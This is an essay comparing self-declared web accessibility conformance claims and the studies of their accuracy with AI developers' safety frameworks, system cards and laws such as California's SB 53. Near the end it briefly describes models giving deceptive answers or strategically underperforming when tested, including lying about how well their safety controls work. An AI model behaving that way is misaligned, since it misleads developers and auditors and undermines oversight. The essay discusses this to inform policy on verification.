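# What Self-Declared Web Accessibility Conformance Teaches About AI Safety Attestations

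## How accessibility claims and AI safety claims are made

Web accessibility is the practice of designing websites and software so that people with disabilities can use them. A blind person may use a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, and someone who cannot hold a mouse may use only the keyboard. A site's owner is usually the first to judge whether it works for such users, by testing the site or paying someone else to test it. The owner then publishes a statement of how far the site meets a technical standard. This is a self-attestation, a statement in which an organisation vouches for its own product or conduct.

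Companies that build the most capable AI models now make self-attestations too. They publish plans for dealing with the severe risks their models could pose, and they report on how they have followed those plans. They have been doing this for only a few years. Organisations have made accessibility claims for more than two decades, and auditors, regulators and courts have tested many of them, so the older practice may be a guide to the newer one. Because few authors have compared the two directly, any parallel between them is mostly inference, and its strength depends on how similar the documents are.

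### The standard behind accessibility claims

Most accessibility claims refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a technical standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international standards body. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.0 appeared in December 2008, version 2.1 in June 2018 and version 2.2 in October 2023. Each new version keeps the earlier requirements, with one exception, and adds new ones.

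W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1* (2025) sets out its requirements as testable success criteria. Criterion 1.4.3 sets a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 between text and background, with a lower ratio for large text. Criterion 1.2.2 requires captions on recorded video with sound. Criterion 2.1.1 requires that a person be able to operate the content using only a keyboard.

W3C grades every criterion A, AA or AAA. Level A covers the most basic requirements, such as keyboard operation. Level AA is stricter, but most web developers can meet it. Level AAA is the strictest, and W3C advises against requiring it for entire sites because some content cannot meet all of its criteria. Laws and purchasing rules therefore tend to require AA.

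WCAG 2.1 has 78 success criteria: 30 at Level A, 20 at AA and 28 at AAA. Toronto Metropolitan University's *About WCAG*, a textbook chapter, gives the same total. The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, a complaint against a seller of overlays (scripts that vendors market as automatic repairs), gives 72, which appears to be a mistake. Version 2.2 adds nine criteria and drops one, for a total of 86. For most purposes, the relevant criteria are the 50 at Levels A and AA in version 2.1. One of these, a rule about well-formed code, has counted as automatically satisfied since W3C issued a correction in 2023, so an AA claim depends on the other 49.

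The levels are cumulative. A page conforms at Level AA only if it satisfies every applicable criterion at both A and AA, or if its owner provides an alternate version that does. Without such an alternate, a page that meets 49 criteria and fails one has the same AA status as a page that fails thirty.

Two further rules stop a site owner from claiming conformance for only the parts that pass. Conformance applies to full pages, so an owner can't exclude a failing panel from a page. It also applies to complete processes. If buying something from an online shop takes five pages and the payment page fails, none of the five conforms.

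### The laws that make claims matter

W3C cannot require anyone to follow WCAG, but laws that adopt it can. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology, which is the main reason software vendors produce accessibility reports. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments under one title and private businesses under another. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA as the technical standard for state and local governments. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave them another year, so those with populations of 50,000 or more must comply from 26 April 2027, and smaller ones from 26 April 2028.

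The European Union has two such laws. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies and requires those bodies to publish accessibility statements. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to a list of products and services that private companies sell, including online shopping and consumer banking. W3C notes that organisations mostly address the Act through WCAG and the European standard EN 301 549, which currently relies on WCAG 2.1.

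### Three documents in which organisations make claims

A WCAG conformance claim is the strictest of the three. The owner of the web pages writes it, and W3C requires it to include the date, the version of the guidelines, the level satisfied, a description of the pages covered, and a list of the web technologies on which the pages rely. A site can conform without a claim, but an owner who displays a conformance logo has made one and must supply the same five items. The required contents do not include a list of failures, because a page with a relevant failure cannot be in the claim.

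Software vendors instead use an Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR), which is read mainly by prospective buyers. A vendor produces an ACR by filling in a blank form from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. The form, the *Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT)* (2025), has one row for each success criterion. In each row, the vendor enters a rating and remarks. For any shortfall, the remarks should identify the features with problems and how they fall short.

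The ratings have standard definitions, although a vendor may use different ones if it gives notice. The General Services Administration's *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* (2023) explains to federal buyers how to read the ratings.

| Rating | Definition in the template | Advice to federal buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | At least one way of using the product meets the criterion with no known defects, or an equivalent is available | The product fully conforms and is generally a safe choice |
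| Partially supports | Some functionality does not meet the criterion | The product does not conform; find out which parts fail |
| Does not support | Most functionality does not meet the criterion | The vendor has built in no accessibility features, or has made minimal efforts |
| Not applicable | The criterion is not relevant to the product | This is not a failure, but check the vendor's reason |

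A fifth rating, "not evaluated", is available only for Level AAA criteria.

The two columns do not quite match. Under ITI's definitions, a rating depends on how much of the product fails, whereas the federal advice treats "does not support" partly as a sign of how hard the vendor tried. The words "without known defects" also weaken the definition of "supports", because a vendor that tests little will know of few defects. *Making VPATs and ACRs More Effective in Procurement*, a guide from the accessibility organisation WebAIM, warns that vendors quite commonly enter "general product knowledge" or similar where the form asks for their evaluation methods. WebAIM wants vendors to name the tools and assistive technologies instead, and to give some indication of who did the testing. ITI also permits "supports" where a criterion does not apply to anything in the product, so a product without video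 can earn that rating for captions. A long column of "supports" may include several such entries.

The accessibility statement is the document the public is most likely to see, often through a link at the foot of a website. The site's owner writes it, and it usually gives the standard, the site's status, its known failures and a contact. wcag22aa-org, an independent reference site, describes it as typically containing a conformance claim in friendlier wording, but many statements list failures that would rule out a formal claim. Public bodies in the EU have to follow a model statement, which declares full, partial or no compliance and lists the inaccessible content. Most other owners can choose their own words.

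### One broken form, written up three ways

Suppose a company sells booking software through the web. New customers have to create an account, and the button that submits the sign-up form responds only to a mouse click. Everything else in the product works. A customer who relies on the keyboard can fill in every field but can't submit the form. The form fails Level A criterion 2.1.1.

This fact would appear in a conformance claim only as an omission. The sign-up page conforms at no level, and if signing up takes three pages, none of the three conforms. The company can either make no claim or make one that covers its help pages and product descriptions but omits the addresses of the sign-up pages. The narrower claim would be true, but a reader would have to check the list of addresses to notice that the sign-up pages were missing. The company also could not issue W3C's formal statement of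 partial conformance, because W3C reserves that for content outside the author's control and for languages that lack accessibility support, and the company built this form itself.

In the ACR, an honest entry for criterion 2.1.1 might read "Partially Supports", with the remark "The submit button on the sign-up form does not respond to the keyboard. Users need a mouse to create an account." Every other row at Levels A and AA might correctly read "Supports". The template has no line for an overall verdict, so the buyer must supply one. Under the all-or-nothing rule the product fails Level AA, but a buyer who does not know the rule will see only one small flaw among fifty rows. The rating also gives little idea of how serious the fault is. The button is a small part of the product's functionality, but a person who cannot press it cannot use any of the rest.

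The company might write in its accessibility statement: "This website partially conforms to WCAG 2.1 Level AA. You cannot currently complete our sign-up form using only a keyboard. Please telephone us and we will create your account." This is the most useful of the three to the customer, who learns about the barrier and a way round it. But "partially conforms" has a looser meaning here than in W3C's rules, and covers anything from a single broken button to a site that is mostly unusable.

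None of these documents is false, but the form would have allowed the company to enter "Supports" in the keyboard row instead.

### Who stands behind a claim

ITI supplies the template, but the vendor is responsible for the integrity of the information it enters. An ACR that a vendor completes from its own tests is first-party attestation, because the vendor is vouching for its own product.

A second-party check is one made by the buyer. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), for example, undertakes in its *Voluntary Product Assessment Template (VPAT) Information* to request and review an Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR) for all newly bought or developed technology. Reviewing a report is less thorough than testing the product, and the General Services Administration advises buyers to run their own tests whenever possible, for example with the federal Trusted Tester procedure.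 WebAIM describes some buyers that collect the ACR and think no more about accessibility, and others that spend hours examining the product by hand.

Third-party verification is a check by someone who neither made the product nor is buying it. Splunk, a software company, based an ACR for one of its products on tests by Level Access, an accessibility firm, which used automated, manual and functional methods on a representative sample. The Washington Post's ACR (2026) also names Level Access. Outside testers bring skill and some distance from the product, but the report is still the vendor's, and testing only a sample can miss a broken form.

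### Safety frameworks and system cards

An AI developer's safety framework is its published plan for assessing severe risks from its models and applying safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The commitments are mostly conditional. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which that capability would become a serious concern. It explains how it will test whether a model has reached that level, and commits to certain safeguards before releasing a model that has.

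A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model. It covers the tests the developer ran, what they showed about the model's risks, and the safeguards in place. The developer writes both the framework, which is a promise about its conduct, and the system card, which is a large part of the public evidence that it kept the promise.

California gave these documents legal weight with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, sets out the duties. The heaviest apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

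Such a company must write a framework for catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors, secures its unreleased models against theft and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new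 text and a justification within 30 days.

When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The company must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its own framework, though the bill makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

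These are first-party claims. A large developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and sets duties similar to California's. The developer must write and follow a framework, report on each model before putting it on the market, and notify the authorities of serious incidents. Unlike California's disclosures, these are written mainly for the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, which receives the full frameworks and model reports. Signatories publish summaries only as far as managing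 systemic risk requires. Under the AI Act itself, a developer can be fined for answering a Commission request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### Whose standard it is

The most important difference between accessibility claims and AI safety claims is that AI developers largely write the standards they claim to meet, while an accessibility claim refers to a standard written by someone else.

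Kirkpatrick and Cooper, in *WCAG 2.1 is a W3C Recommendation*, describe how W3C's working group chose the 17 new criteria in version 2.1. Each criterion had to be clear, useful to users, realistic to implement and evaluate, and not redundant. The group decided by consensus and postponed many good suggestions because they did not yet meet these requirements. Implementers then tried the chosen criteria on different kinds of website. Industry took part throughout, and Kirkpatrick, an editor of the standard, worked for Adobe. But a vendor in the group still cannot rewrite the keyboard criterion after its own sign-up form has failed to meet it.

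California's AI bill has no equivalent of WCAG and "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A large developer must explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and then follow that framework. A critic can show that an accessibility claim is false by comparing the website with WCAG, but showing that a developer's claim of compliance is false means comparing the developer's conduct with its own framework. A vague commitment is hard to break, and a developer that sets itself an easy test and passes it can truthfully claim compliance. The developer can also change the test if it publishes the change and its reasons.

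The lack of a common standard also makes omissions harder to notice. Under Information Technology Industry Council rules, a vendor may leave out a whole level of WCAG, but it may not delete individual criteria from a level on which it reports. The vendor therefore has to include the keyboard row and put something in it. Suppose an AI developer's framework promises a test of hacking ability before every release, and the developer skips the test for one model. The system card follows no shared list of tests, so it need not contain an empty row for the missing result. A reader would discover the omission only by comparing the card with the framework. If the framework had never promised the test, that comparison would show no omission.

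The EU Code partly closes this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and it specifies in some detail what a framework must contain, but signatories still define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable.

Accessibility may be moving a little towards the AI model. W3C (2026), in a September working draft of *W3C Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 3.0*, proposes to add "assertions" to the testable requirements. An assertion is a formal claim by a person or organisation about the procedures it follows. For example, an organisation could assert that it has a style guide for captions, or that it tested its captions with people who need them and fixed or mitigated the problems they found. For the usability test, it would have to publish who is making the assertion and when the test took place. The draft only recommends recording the number of participants and the problems they found,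 and those records would be internal. Assertions are much closer to a developer's statement that it followed its safety process than anything in WCAG 2 is. Under the draft, an organisation can conform without making any assertions, but the working group has not decided whether to keep that rule and expects the draft to need several more years of work.

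## Four views of what the accessibility record shows

People who work with accessibility claims disagree about what they have learned, and the disagreement extends to AI. ITI, which publishes the vendors' template, sees little need for outsiders to check a vendor's report. The California senator who wrote SB 53 relied on a similar kind of disclosure. Librarians and disability advocates want products tested independently, and many AI researchers want the same for AI. One accessibility practitioner thinks the tests measure the wrong thing. One could also doubt that websites have much to teach about AI.

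### Disclosure backed by liability is enough

ITI's *VPAT*, a web page for users of the template, supports self-reporting. It says a report shouldn't need a third-party review because the product's owner "will likely have the most accurate information" about its features. This is reasonable, since an outside tester who spends two days with a large piece of software may never open half of its screens. ITI does not review or certify reports, but if a government buyer demands an outside audit, it tells vendors to follow the buyer's instructions.

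According to ITI's *Voluntary Product Accessibility Template* (2025), each report is meant to help buyers make "preliminary assessments" and must give a contact for follow-up questions. Because vendors fill in the same rows, buyers can compare products. Harvard University's *How to Interpret a VPAT* says a quick assessment does not require extensive knowledge of the standards. The University of Arizona's *VPAT Review* lists questions for vendors, such as when they last tested the product and how they plan to fix the problems they reported. If a vendor has no report, the university suggests making a report a condition of the contract.

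Some vendors do report honestly. The accessibility consultant Karl Groves found Adobe's reports detailed, clear and open about the products' shortcomings. His praise carries some weight because it appears in *Why a Third Party Should Prepare Your VPAT/GPAT*, which argues against self-reporting. But the reports help buyers compare products only if buyers read them, and Copim, a British open-access publishing project, observes that librarians do not commonly seek them out when making decisions.

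ITI's argument is more about knowledge and comparison than liability, and its template includes a space for the vendor's legal disclaimer. SB 53 makes the liability explicit. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, first proposed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and exposed developers to liability if they skipped it and something went wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener called SB 53 a transparency law, which lets developers decide how to manage risk but requires them to be open about it. He expected public "blowback" against any company that neglected safety, and predicted "pretty good compliance" because so many people would be watching.

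Publication is therefore central to the design. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasts California's public posting with the European approach, in which developers disclose their plans privately to an agency. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law, so the public need not depend entirely on what the company publishes. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the Attorney General can seek penalties if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to comply with its own framework.

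SB 53's penalties are small, though. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large. The law creates no new liability for harm caused by an AI system, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. Wiener conceded that the lack of private lawsuits makes the law "a little bit harder to enforce". It will probably have to rely more on companies' fear of embarrassment than on their fear of a fine.

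### Claims need independent verification

The American Foundation for the Blind's *Novices Guide to VPATs* warns readers not to treat a vendor's report as proof that a product is accessible, because anyone can write one. Tucker, Rall and Ireton (2026) add in *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates* that the people who compile these reports are often the people with the most to gain from a flattering one.

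Tucker and colleagues, who work in a university library, also show why buyers' ability to ask questions may not be much of a safeguard. One of the four librarians they interviewed was rushing to assess about 100 providers on top of a normal job, and another felt "woefully underprepared" for the work. The librarians wanted independent tests, but favoured pooling the work so that every library didn't have to repeat the same test on the same database. Pooling would also give libraries more leverage over vendors.

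A common template doesn't guarantee comparable answers either. Groves describes an Oracle report in which every comment declared that the product met the standard "subject to the remarks on the right", but Oracle had entered no remarks. In its *Guidelines on the use of accessibility award criteria suitable for public procurement* (2026), the European standards body ETSI advises public buyers that a general assurance of conformity is not enough and that they need to see the methods and detailed results. Ideally, someone other than the developer should do the audit, though ETSI tells buyers to consider whether bidders can afford one.

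*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view for AI. It calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. One reason is that a company's staff may share the same blind spots. Its safety team may also come under pressure to narrow its tests or approve a model early so that the company can meet a launch date, a deadline that an outside auditor doesn't have.

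More publicity would not solve the problem, in their view, because developers have good reasons to keep some of the relevant facts secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help someone do so. Accessibility is different because anyone can test a public website. Brundage and colleagues also argue that honest developers need audits. Without them, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for the same precautions.

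Government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety issues in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. This is some evidence that outside testing finds problems, and a good reason to allow it, but it doesn't show how often developers' published claims are wrong.

Anthropic, which supports SB 53, called the bill a "trust but verify" approach, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify anything. Enforcement will depend on journalists and whistleblowers, and on the Attorney General suspecting a violation. ARI seems right, because a company can break a promise in private for a long time before any of them notices.

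Audits can fail too. Smashing Magazine's *Why Accessibility Is An Operational Capability, Not A Feature* (2026) describes an "audit trap" in which a company hires a firm, receives a list of 200 findings, fixes some of them and files the report. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could likewise become a "checkbox exercise", and they accept that a correct finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They also acknowledge that auditors need meaningful standards. A rigorous audit against a poor standard will only confirm that the company has met that standard.

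### Conformance is the wrong target

*Safe on Paper*, a personal blog essay by pawn002, directly compares accessibility with AI safety. The author built Contrast Chaser, a tool for choosing readable colour combinations, and its use spread across US federal agencies. By 2022, people in the author's part of the government widely regarded accessible charts and maps as a solved problem. The author disagreed because the tool relied on a WCAG contrast formula that passes some combinations people with low vision struggle to read. Most users had learned which colours passed without learning why.

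To improve the tool, the author had to win over colleagues who worried about delays, others who worried about liability, and others whose job was to keep the rules consistent. The author eventually succeeded, but concluded that a standard becomes very hard to correct once it is part of contracts, laws and office routine. The author predicts the same for AI. Agencies are starting to cite particular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for models, and developers who aim for a good score may improve their scores without getting better at recognising danger.

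The essay proposes three remedies:

- **Plan for revision.** Evaluation standards should have expiry dates, and a named process for replacing a set of benchmarks when better evidence arrives.
- **Ask for evidence of outcomes.** Whoever relies on an evaluation should have to show that it catches the failures it is meant to catch, including failures that affect the people most at risk.
- **Give affected people a seat.** They should belong to the working groups that write the standards. More than 40 organisations signed one objection about WCAG's gaps on cognitive and learning disabilities, but signing an objection gave them no say in the decision.

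The call for evidence of outcomes is the most useful of these for severe AI risks. Researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a test works, but they could give a model a known dangerous ability and check whether the evaluation detects it. The case for expiry dates is weaker. An AI developer can already change its own framework by publishing the new version and a justification, so the greater danger at present may be that standards change too easily. California's law also provides for some revision, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

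Seats for affected people make the most sense when some people clearly bear more of the risk than others. The essay's examples are a denied benefit and a missed medical alert. These harms are serious, but very different from the mass-casualty events that SB 53 covers, where almost anyone could be a victim.

*Safe on Paper* is one practitioner's account. It contains no measurements of how often conforming designs fail people, and no example of an AI benchmark too entrenched to replace. Its claim that people with low vision had no structured role in revising WCAG is also overstated, since W3C had a low vision task force when it was drafting version 2.1.

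Even so, ITI accepts part of the argument. It warns that a person with a disability may struggle with a conforming product, and that a product that fails some requirements may be perfectly accessible to someone who doesn't need the missing feature. On its policy page *Accessibility*, ITI also urges governments to focus on outcomes instead of technical prescriptions. But ITI wants outcome-based rules to give manufacturers more freedom, whereas pawn002 supports them because manufacturers would have more to prove.

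Outcomes are also hard to measure. ETSI values usability tests with disabled people because they expose barriers, but doesn't consider them conclusive. If five people complete a task, a sixth with a different disability may still fail, and the five may have succeeded because someone coached them.

### Accessibility is a poor guide to AI

The last view is an argument from the differences between the two fields. Much of its material comes from Brundage and colleagues, but they do not draw its conclusion. They think AI has a good deal to learn from how other industries check their claims.

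People affected by a web accessibility failure often notice it. A keyboard user who reaches a broken sign-up form knows at once that something is wrong, and can complain or sue. Some barriers are less obvious, and a blind customer may not realise that a screen reader has skipped a price, but people with disabilities still check accessibility claims every day by using websites. A dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until someone misuses it, and the model may not even be on sale. SB 53 partly addresses this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must regularly send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, though they can only report risks they have found.

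A company can fix an inaccessible booking form and take bookings by telephone in the meantime. The fix may come too late for someone who has missed a deadline, though later customers will be able to use the form. But the deaths of hundreds of people in an AI-assisted attack cannot be undone. Accessibility regulators have had more than two decades to learn from mistakes. Brundage and colleagues note that serious oversight of other technologies often began only after a disaster, and they want AI oversight to begin before one.

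The two fields also differ in size. A researcher can sample a few hundred accessibility claims from millions of websites and estimate how many are false, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, too few to calculate a meaningful error rate. The small number does make supervision easier. A government could afford to send a team of experts into each leading AI company, though it could never test every website by hand.

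Accessibility testers also have a more settled standard. WCAG has set the same minimum contrast for ordinary text since 2008, and anyone can check it with a free tool. AI evaluators have no agreed figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. pawn002 would reasonably object that the contrast rule is wrong for some readers, but people can still agree on whether a website has met it.

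The deepest difference is that an AI system may react to being tested. A broken button on a website stays broken when an auditor tests it, although websites change often and ETSI warns that an accessibility assessment can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable models will be more likely to give deceptive answers or strategically underperform. California requires developers to report such deception if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's office gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safety controls are working. An honest developer and an independent auditor could both believe such a model and publish a false claim in good faith.

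These differences make accessibility a better source of warnings than of reassurance. If accessibility claims are often wrong even though the public can check them, we should worry about claims that the public can't check. We can infer much less about AI if accessibility claims are mostly right. Even the warning needs some care, because a small software vendor may get its report wrong because it doesn't understand WCAG, while the leading AI developers have far more expertise and attract far more scrutiny.

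### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is about how accurate vendors' claims are. Disclosure works if most claims are true or if readers can spot the false ones. People who want verification expect the claims to contain errors that favor the vendor and that buyers miss.

Supporters of disclosure see a published list of known failures as a sign that the system is working, while sceptics want to know whether the organisation has used its exceptions to leave out the parts that matter most.

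If software could reliably find and repair barriers, part of the argument might be unnecessary, since checking would take little work and vendors would have less excuse for a false claim. Many failures take human judgement to spot, so ETSI treats automated results as only indicative. pawn002 thinks automated scores can do harm because people learn to trust them.

If meeting the WCAG criteria does little for disabled users, then even truthful vendors and careful auditors are giving buyers the wrong information.

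Lawsuits matter most to the case for disclosure, which depends on companies being penalized for lying. If few people sue, or if companies settle and leave the accessibility barrier in place, the threat of liability won't deter false claims.

Supporters of verification likewise need to show that outside auditors find what vendors miss, and that they report it even when the vendor is paying. Brundage and colleagues are worried enough about vendors paying their own auditors to call for urgent work on alternatives.

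## Do accessibility claims match what testing finds?

University librarians have done much of the direct testing of vendors' accessibility reports, by testing the products themselves and comparing the results with what the vendors reported. They do this because the law holds a library responsible if a blind student can't use one of the hundreds of research databases it pays other companies for. Librarians usually call a completed ACR a VPAT, after the template.

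### Seventeen reports and an automated scan

*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) examines reports from 17 vendors to Western Kentucky University. Each report covered the 16 web checkpoints in the version of Section 508 then in force. The vendors claimed full compliance with 64% of the checkpoints they considered applicable, and partial compliance with another 24%.

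DeLancey then ran a program called Compliance Sheriff on three pages of each product: the main page, the first page of results from a simple search, and one full-text article. The 17 reports contained 16 answers each, or 272 in total, and the program could check 189 of them automatically. An answer counted as wrong if the scan found a problem where the vendor had claimed full compliance or said the checkpoint did not apply. By that definition, 37 of the 189 answers (19.6%) were wrong. Only one of the 17 reports had no discrepancies.

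Most of the errors came from the checkpoints for images, forms and frames (sections of a page that load separate content). Nine vendors claimed that all their images had text descriptions for screen readers, but the scan found images without them in six of those products. Twelve vendors claimed full compliance for their forms, but at least 16 of the 17 products had some problem with a form. Fifteen vendors either claimed that their frames had titles or said the rule did not apply to them, yet 13 products had untitled frames. Together, these counts imply that the three checkpoints accounted for at least 28 of the 37 errors. The errors ranged from minor ones, such as an untitled frame around a social media button, to serious ones, such as an unlabelled search box that a screen-reader user might not recognise as one.

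The 19.6% figure probably understates how often a claim of full compliance was wrong, because the 189 answers include many in which the vendor admitted a problem, and these could not count as errors under DeLancey's definition. For image descriptions, six of the nine claims of full compliance were false. However, nobody checked the remaining 83 answers. If all of them were correct, the error rate across the 272 would be 13.6%.

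DeLancey had good reason to expect that a fuller check would find more errors. A database may have thousands of pages, and a scan of three will miss any faults on the rest. None of the scanned pages contained video, so the scan could not test vendors' claims about captions. Even on the pages it scans, a program can detect that a chart has no description but cannot judge whether the word "chart" is an adequate one. DeLancey checked every error the program reported and discarded the false alarms, so the study is much more likely to have missed real errors than to have counted false ones.

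### 227 databases tested by hand

Willis and O'Reilly (2020), in *Filling the Gap in Database Usability*, used a slower method. They trained a graduate student to test all 351 databases to which Wichita State University subscribed, using a keyboard and a screen reader. The student examined each platform and at least three items in it, checking such things as image descriptions, captions, and whether a keyboard user could get stuck. Vendors had supplied reports for 227 of the databases, and Willis and O'Reilly compared those reports with the student's results:

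| Result | Databases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The report matched on every criterion tested | 10 | 4% |
| The report differed on one criterion ("partial match") | 138 | 61% |
| The report differed on two or more criteria | 79 | 35% |

Tucker and colleagues give the share of full matches as 10% in their review of earlier research. They seem to have mistaken the number of databases for a percentage.

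A report rated a "partial match" was wrong on only one criterion. The 138 partial matches and 79 poorer reports contain at least 296 wrong answers. Willis and O'Reilly compared up to 11 criteria per database, or at most 2,497 answers, so at least about 12% of the answers were wrong. That is not far from DeLancey's result. In both studies, testing confirmed most individual answers, but only about one report in twenty was entirely correct. Under WCAG's all-or-nothing rule, a single wrong answer can make a claim of conformance false.

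The most common mismatch involved skip links, which let a keyboard user jump past the menus at the top of a page. Of the 227 databases with reports, 159 had problems with them. Often the link existed but led to the wrong place. On a search page, for example, it might take the user to a column of filters with no easy way to get past them to the results. A scan that checked only whether a link existed would have passed that page.

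The sample is smaller than it looks. Willis and O'Reilly say that 48 vendors, 62% of the total, supplied no report, which leaves about 29 that did. Some of those vendors put dozens of databases on one platform, so a single bad skip link could produce dozens of mismatches. One student did all the testing, and even experts sometimes disagree about whether a page passes. The study is strong evidence that reports contain errors, but its percentages could be quite different with other vendors.

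Databases with accessibility reports averaged 74% across the library's tests, against 67% for those without. The gap was wider for keyboard navigation, at 94% against 74%, though databases without reports did better on tables and downloadable files. Databases with reports may score higher overall because their vendors are larger or take more interest in accessibility.

### Reading a report for warning signs

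Few buyers can test 351 databases. In *Trust, But Verify*, Zavala and Reidsma (2020) wanted a check that almost anyone on a library's staff could do. They opened a typical page from each of seven vendors, ran a free browser tool called WAVE, and pressed Tab repeatedly to see whether they could move through the page without a mouse. This took three to five minutes per vendor. Every product had problems that its accessibility report did not mention.

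The seven were mostly large vendors, chosen for their cost or because a contract was due for renewal, so they are not a representative sample. ProQuest and EBSCO disclosed several problems in recent reports, and these mostly matched what Zavala and Reidsma found. Wiley disclosed many problems, but testing also found faults in areas where it had reported doing well. Taylor & Francis reported that its platform met every guideline, yet it had the most problems. For example, a keyboard user who reached the sharing buttons at the end of the page could not get back to the article.

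A buyer who compared only the ratings would have preferred Taylor & Francis to ProQuest. Zavala and Reidsma instead treat a perfect report as a red flag, because they had never come across a vendor's site that met every guideline. A "partially supports" rating with details suggests that somebody tested the product.

Roselli's *How I Evaluate an ACR (VPAT®)* explains how a specialist reads the rest of the document. The product name and version should match what the buyer is considering. The report should be as recent as possible if the vendor updates the product continuously, and less than a year old in most other cases. The notes at the front may exclude whole features from the report. The methods section should give version numbers for the browsers and assistive technologies. A product tested only with Apple's browser and screen reader has not had a thorough review. Roselli is "very wary"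 when the vendor wrote the report, less so when a recognised accessibility consultancy did, and checks the record of any unfamiliar consultancy.

Roselli also expects remarks in every row, detailed enough for a buyer to reproduce any fault. The vendor of the booking software, whose sign-up button responds only to a mouse, might rate keyboard access "Supports" and remark that "all functionality is operable through a keyboard", which only repeats the criterion. If the vendor instead writes that testers completed sign-up, search and payment in two named browsers using only the keyboard, the buyer can try the same tasks and find the broken button in a minute or two.

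A reader can catch careless reports this way, but a vendor could still pass by writing false remarks that are detailed and plausible. Roselli therefore calls an ACR only a starting point.

### Newer reports are easier to get

When DeLancey's library began asking for reports in 2013, only one of the 17 vendors had published its own. One took nine months to supply a report, and another had not supplied one after ten. By contrast, all 15 vendors that Tucker and colleagues examined for their 2026 paper had a report. Thirteen had put theirs on their websites, and the other two sent theirs quickly when asked. Ten of the reports dated from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2022.

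Vendors still do most of the assessing themselves. Among those that named an assessor, seven did the work internally, and two or three used an outside firm. (The paper gives a total of nine, but its categories add up to ten.) Several large publishers now have accessibility departments, and nearly every vendor named at least one testing tool. The professional societies that publish journals gave less information, and only two identified who compiled the report.

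Tucker and colleagues did not test whether the reports were accurate. The best sign of progress comes from one librarian they interviewed, who had more than ten years' experience and thought accuracy had measurably improved. The same librarian still advised against taking reports at face value, and another interviewee had recently received reports that were five or six years old. Vendors have clearly become better at producing reports, but nobody seems to have repeated the earlier accuracy studies to see whether accuracy has improved as much.

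### What government inspectors find

UK public bodies must publish an accessibility statement for each of their websites and apps. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of central government, inspects the statement and the site. Its *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers January 2022 to September 2024. GDS took most of the sites from randomised lists of public bodies, so the results should be more representative than those of the library studies.

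GDS gave 1,151 websites a "simplified" test, in which inspectors ran an automated checker on a few pages and then tried the keyboard, zoomed in and looked at any video. They found no problems on 10 of the websites. GDS also tested 52 websites and 21 apps in detail against all the A and AA criteria, and found problems with every one.

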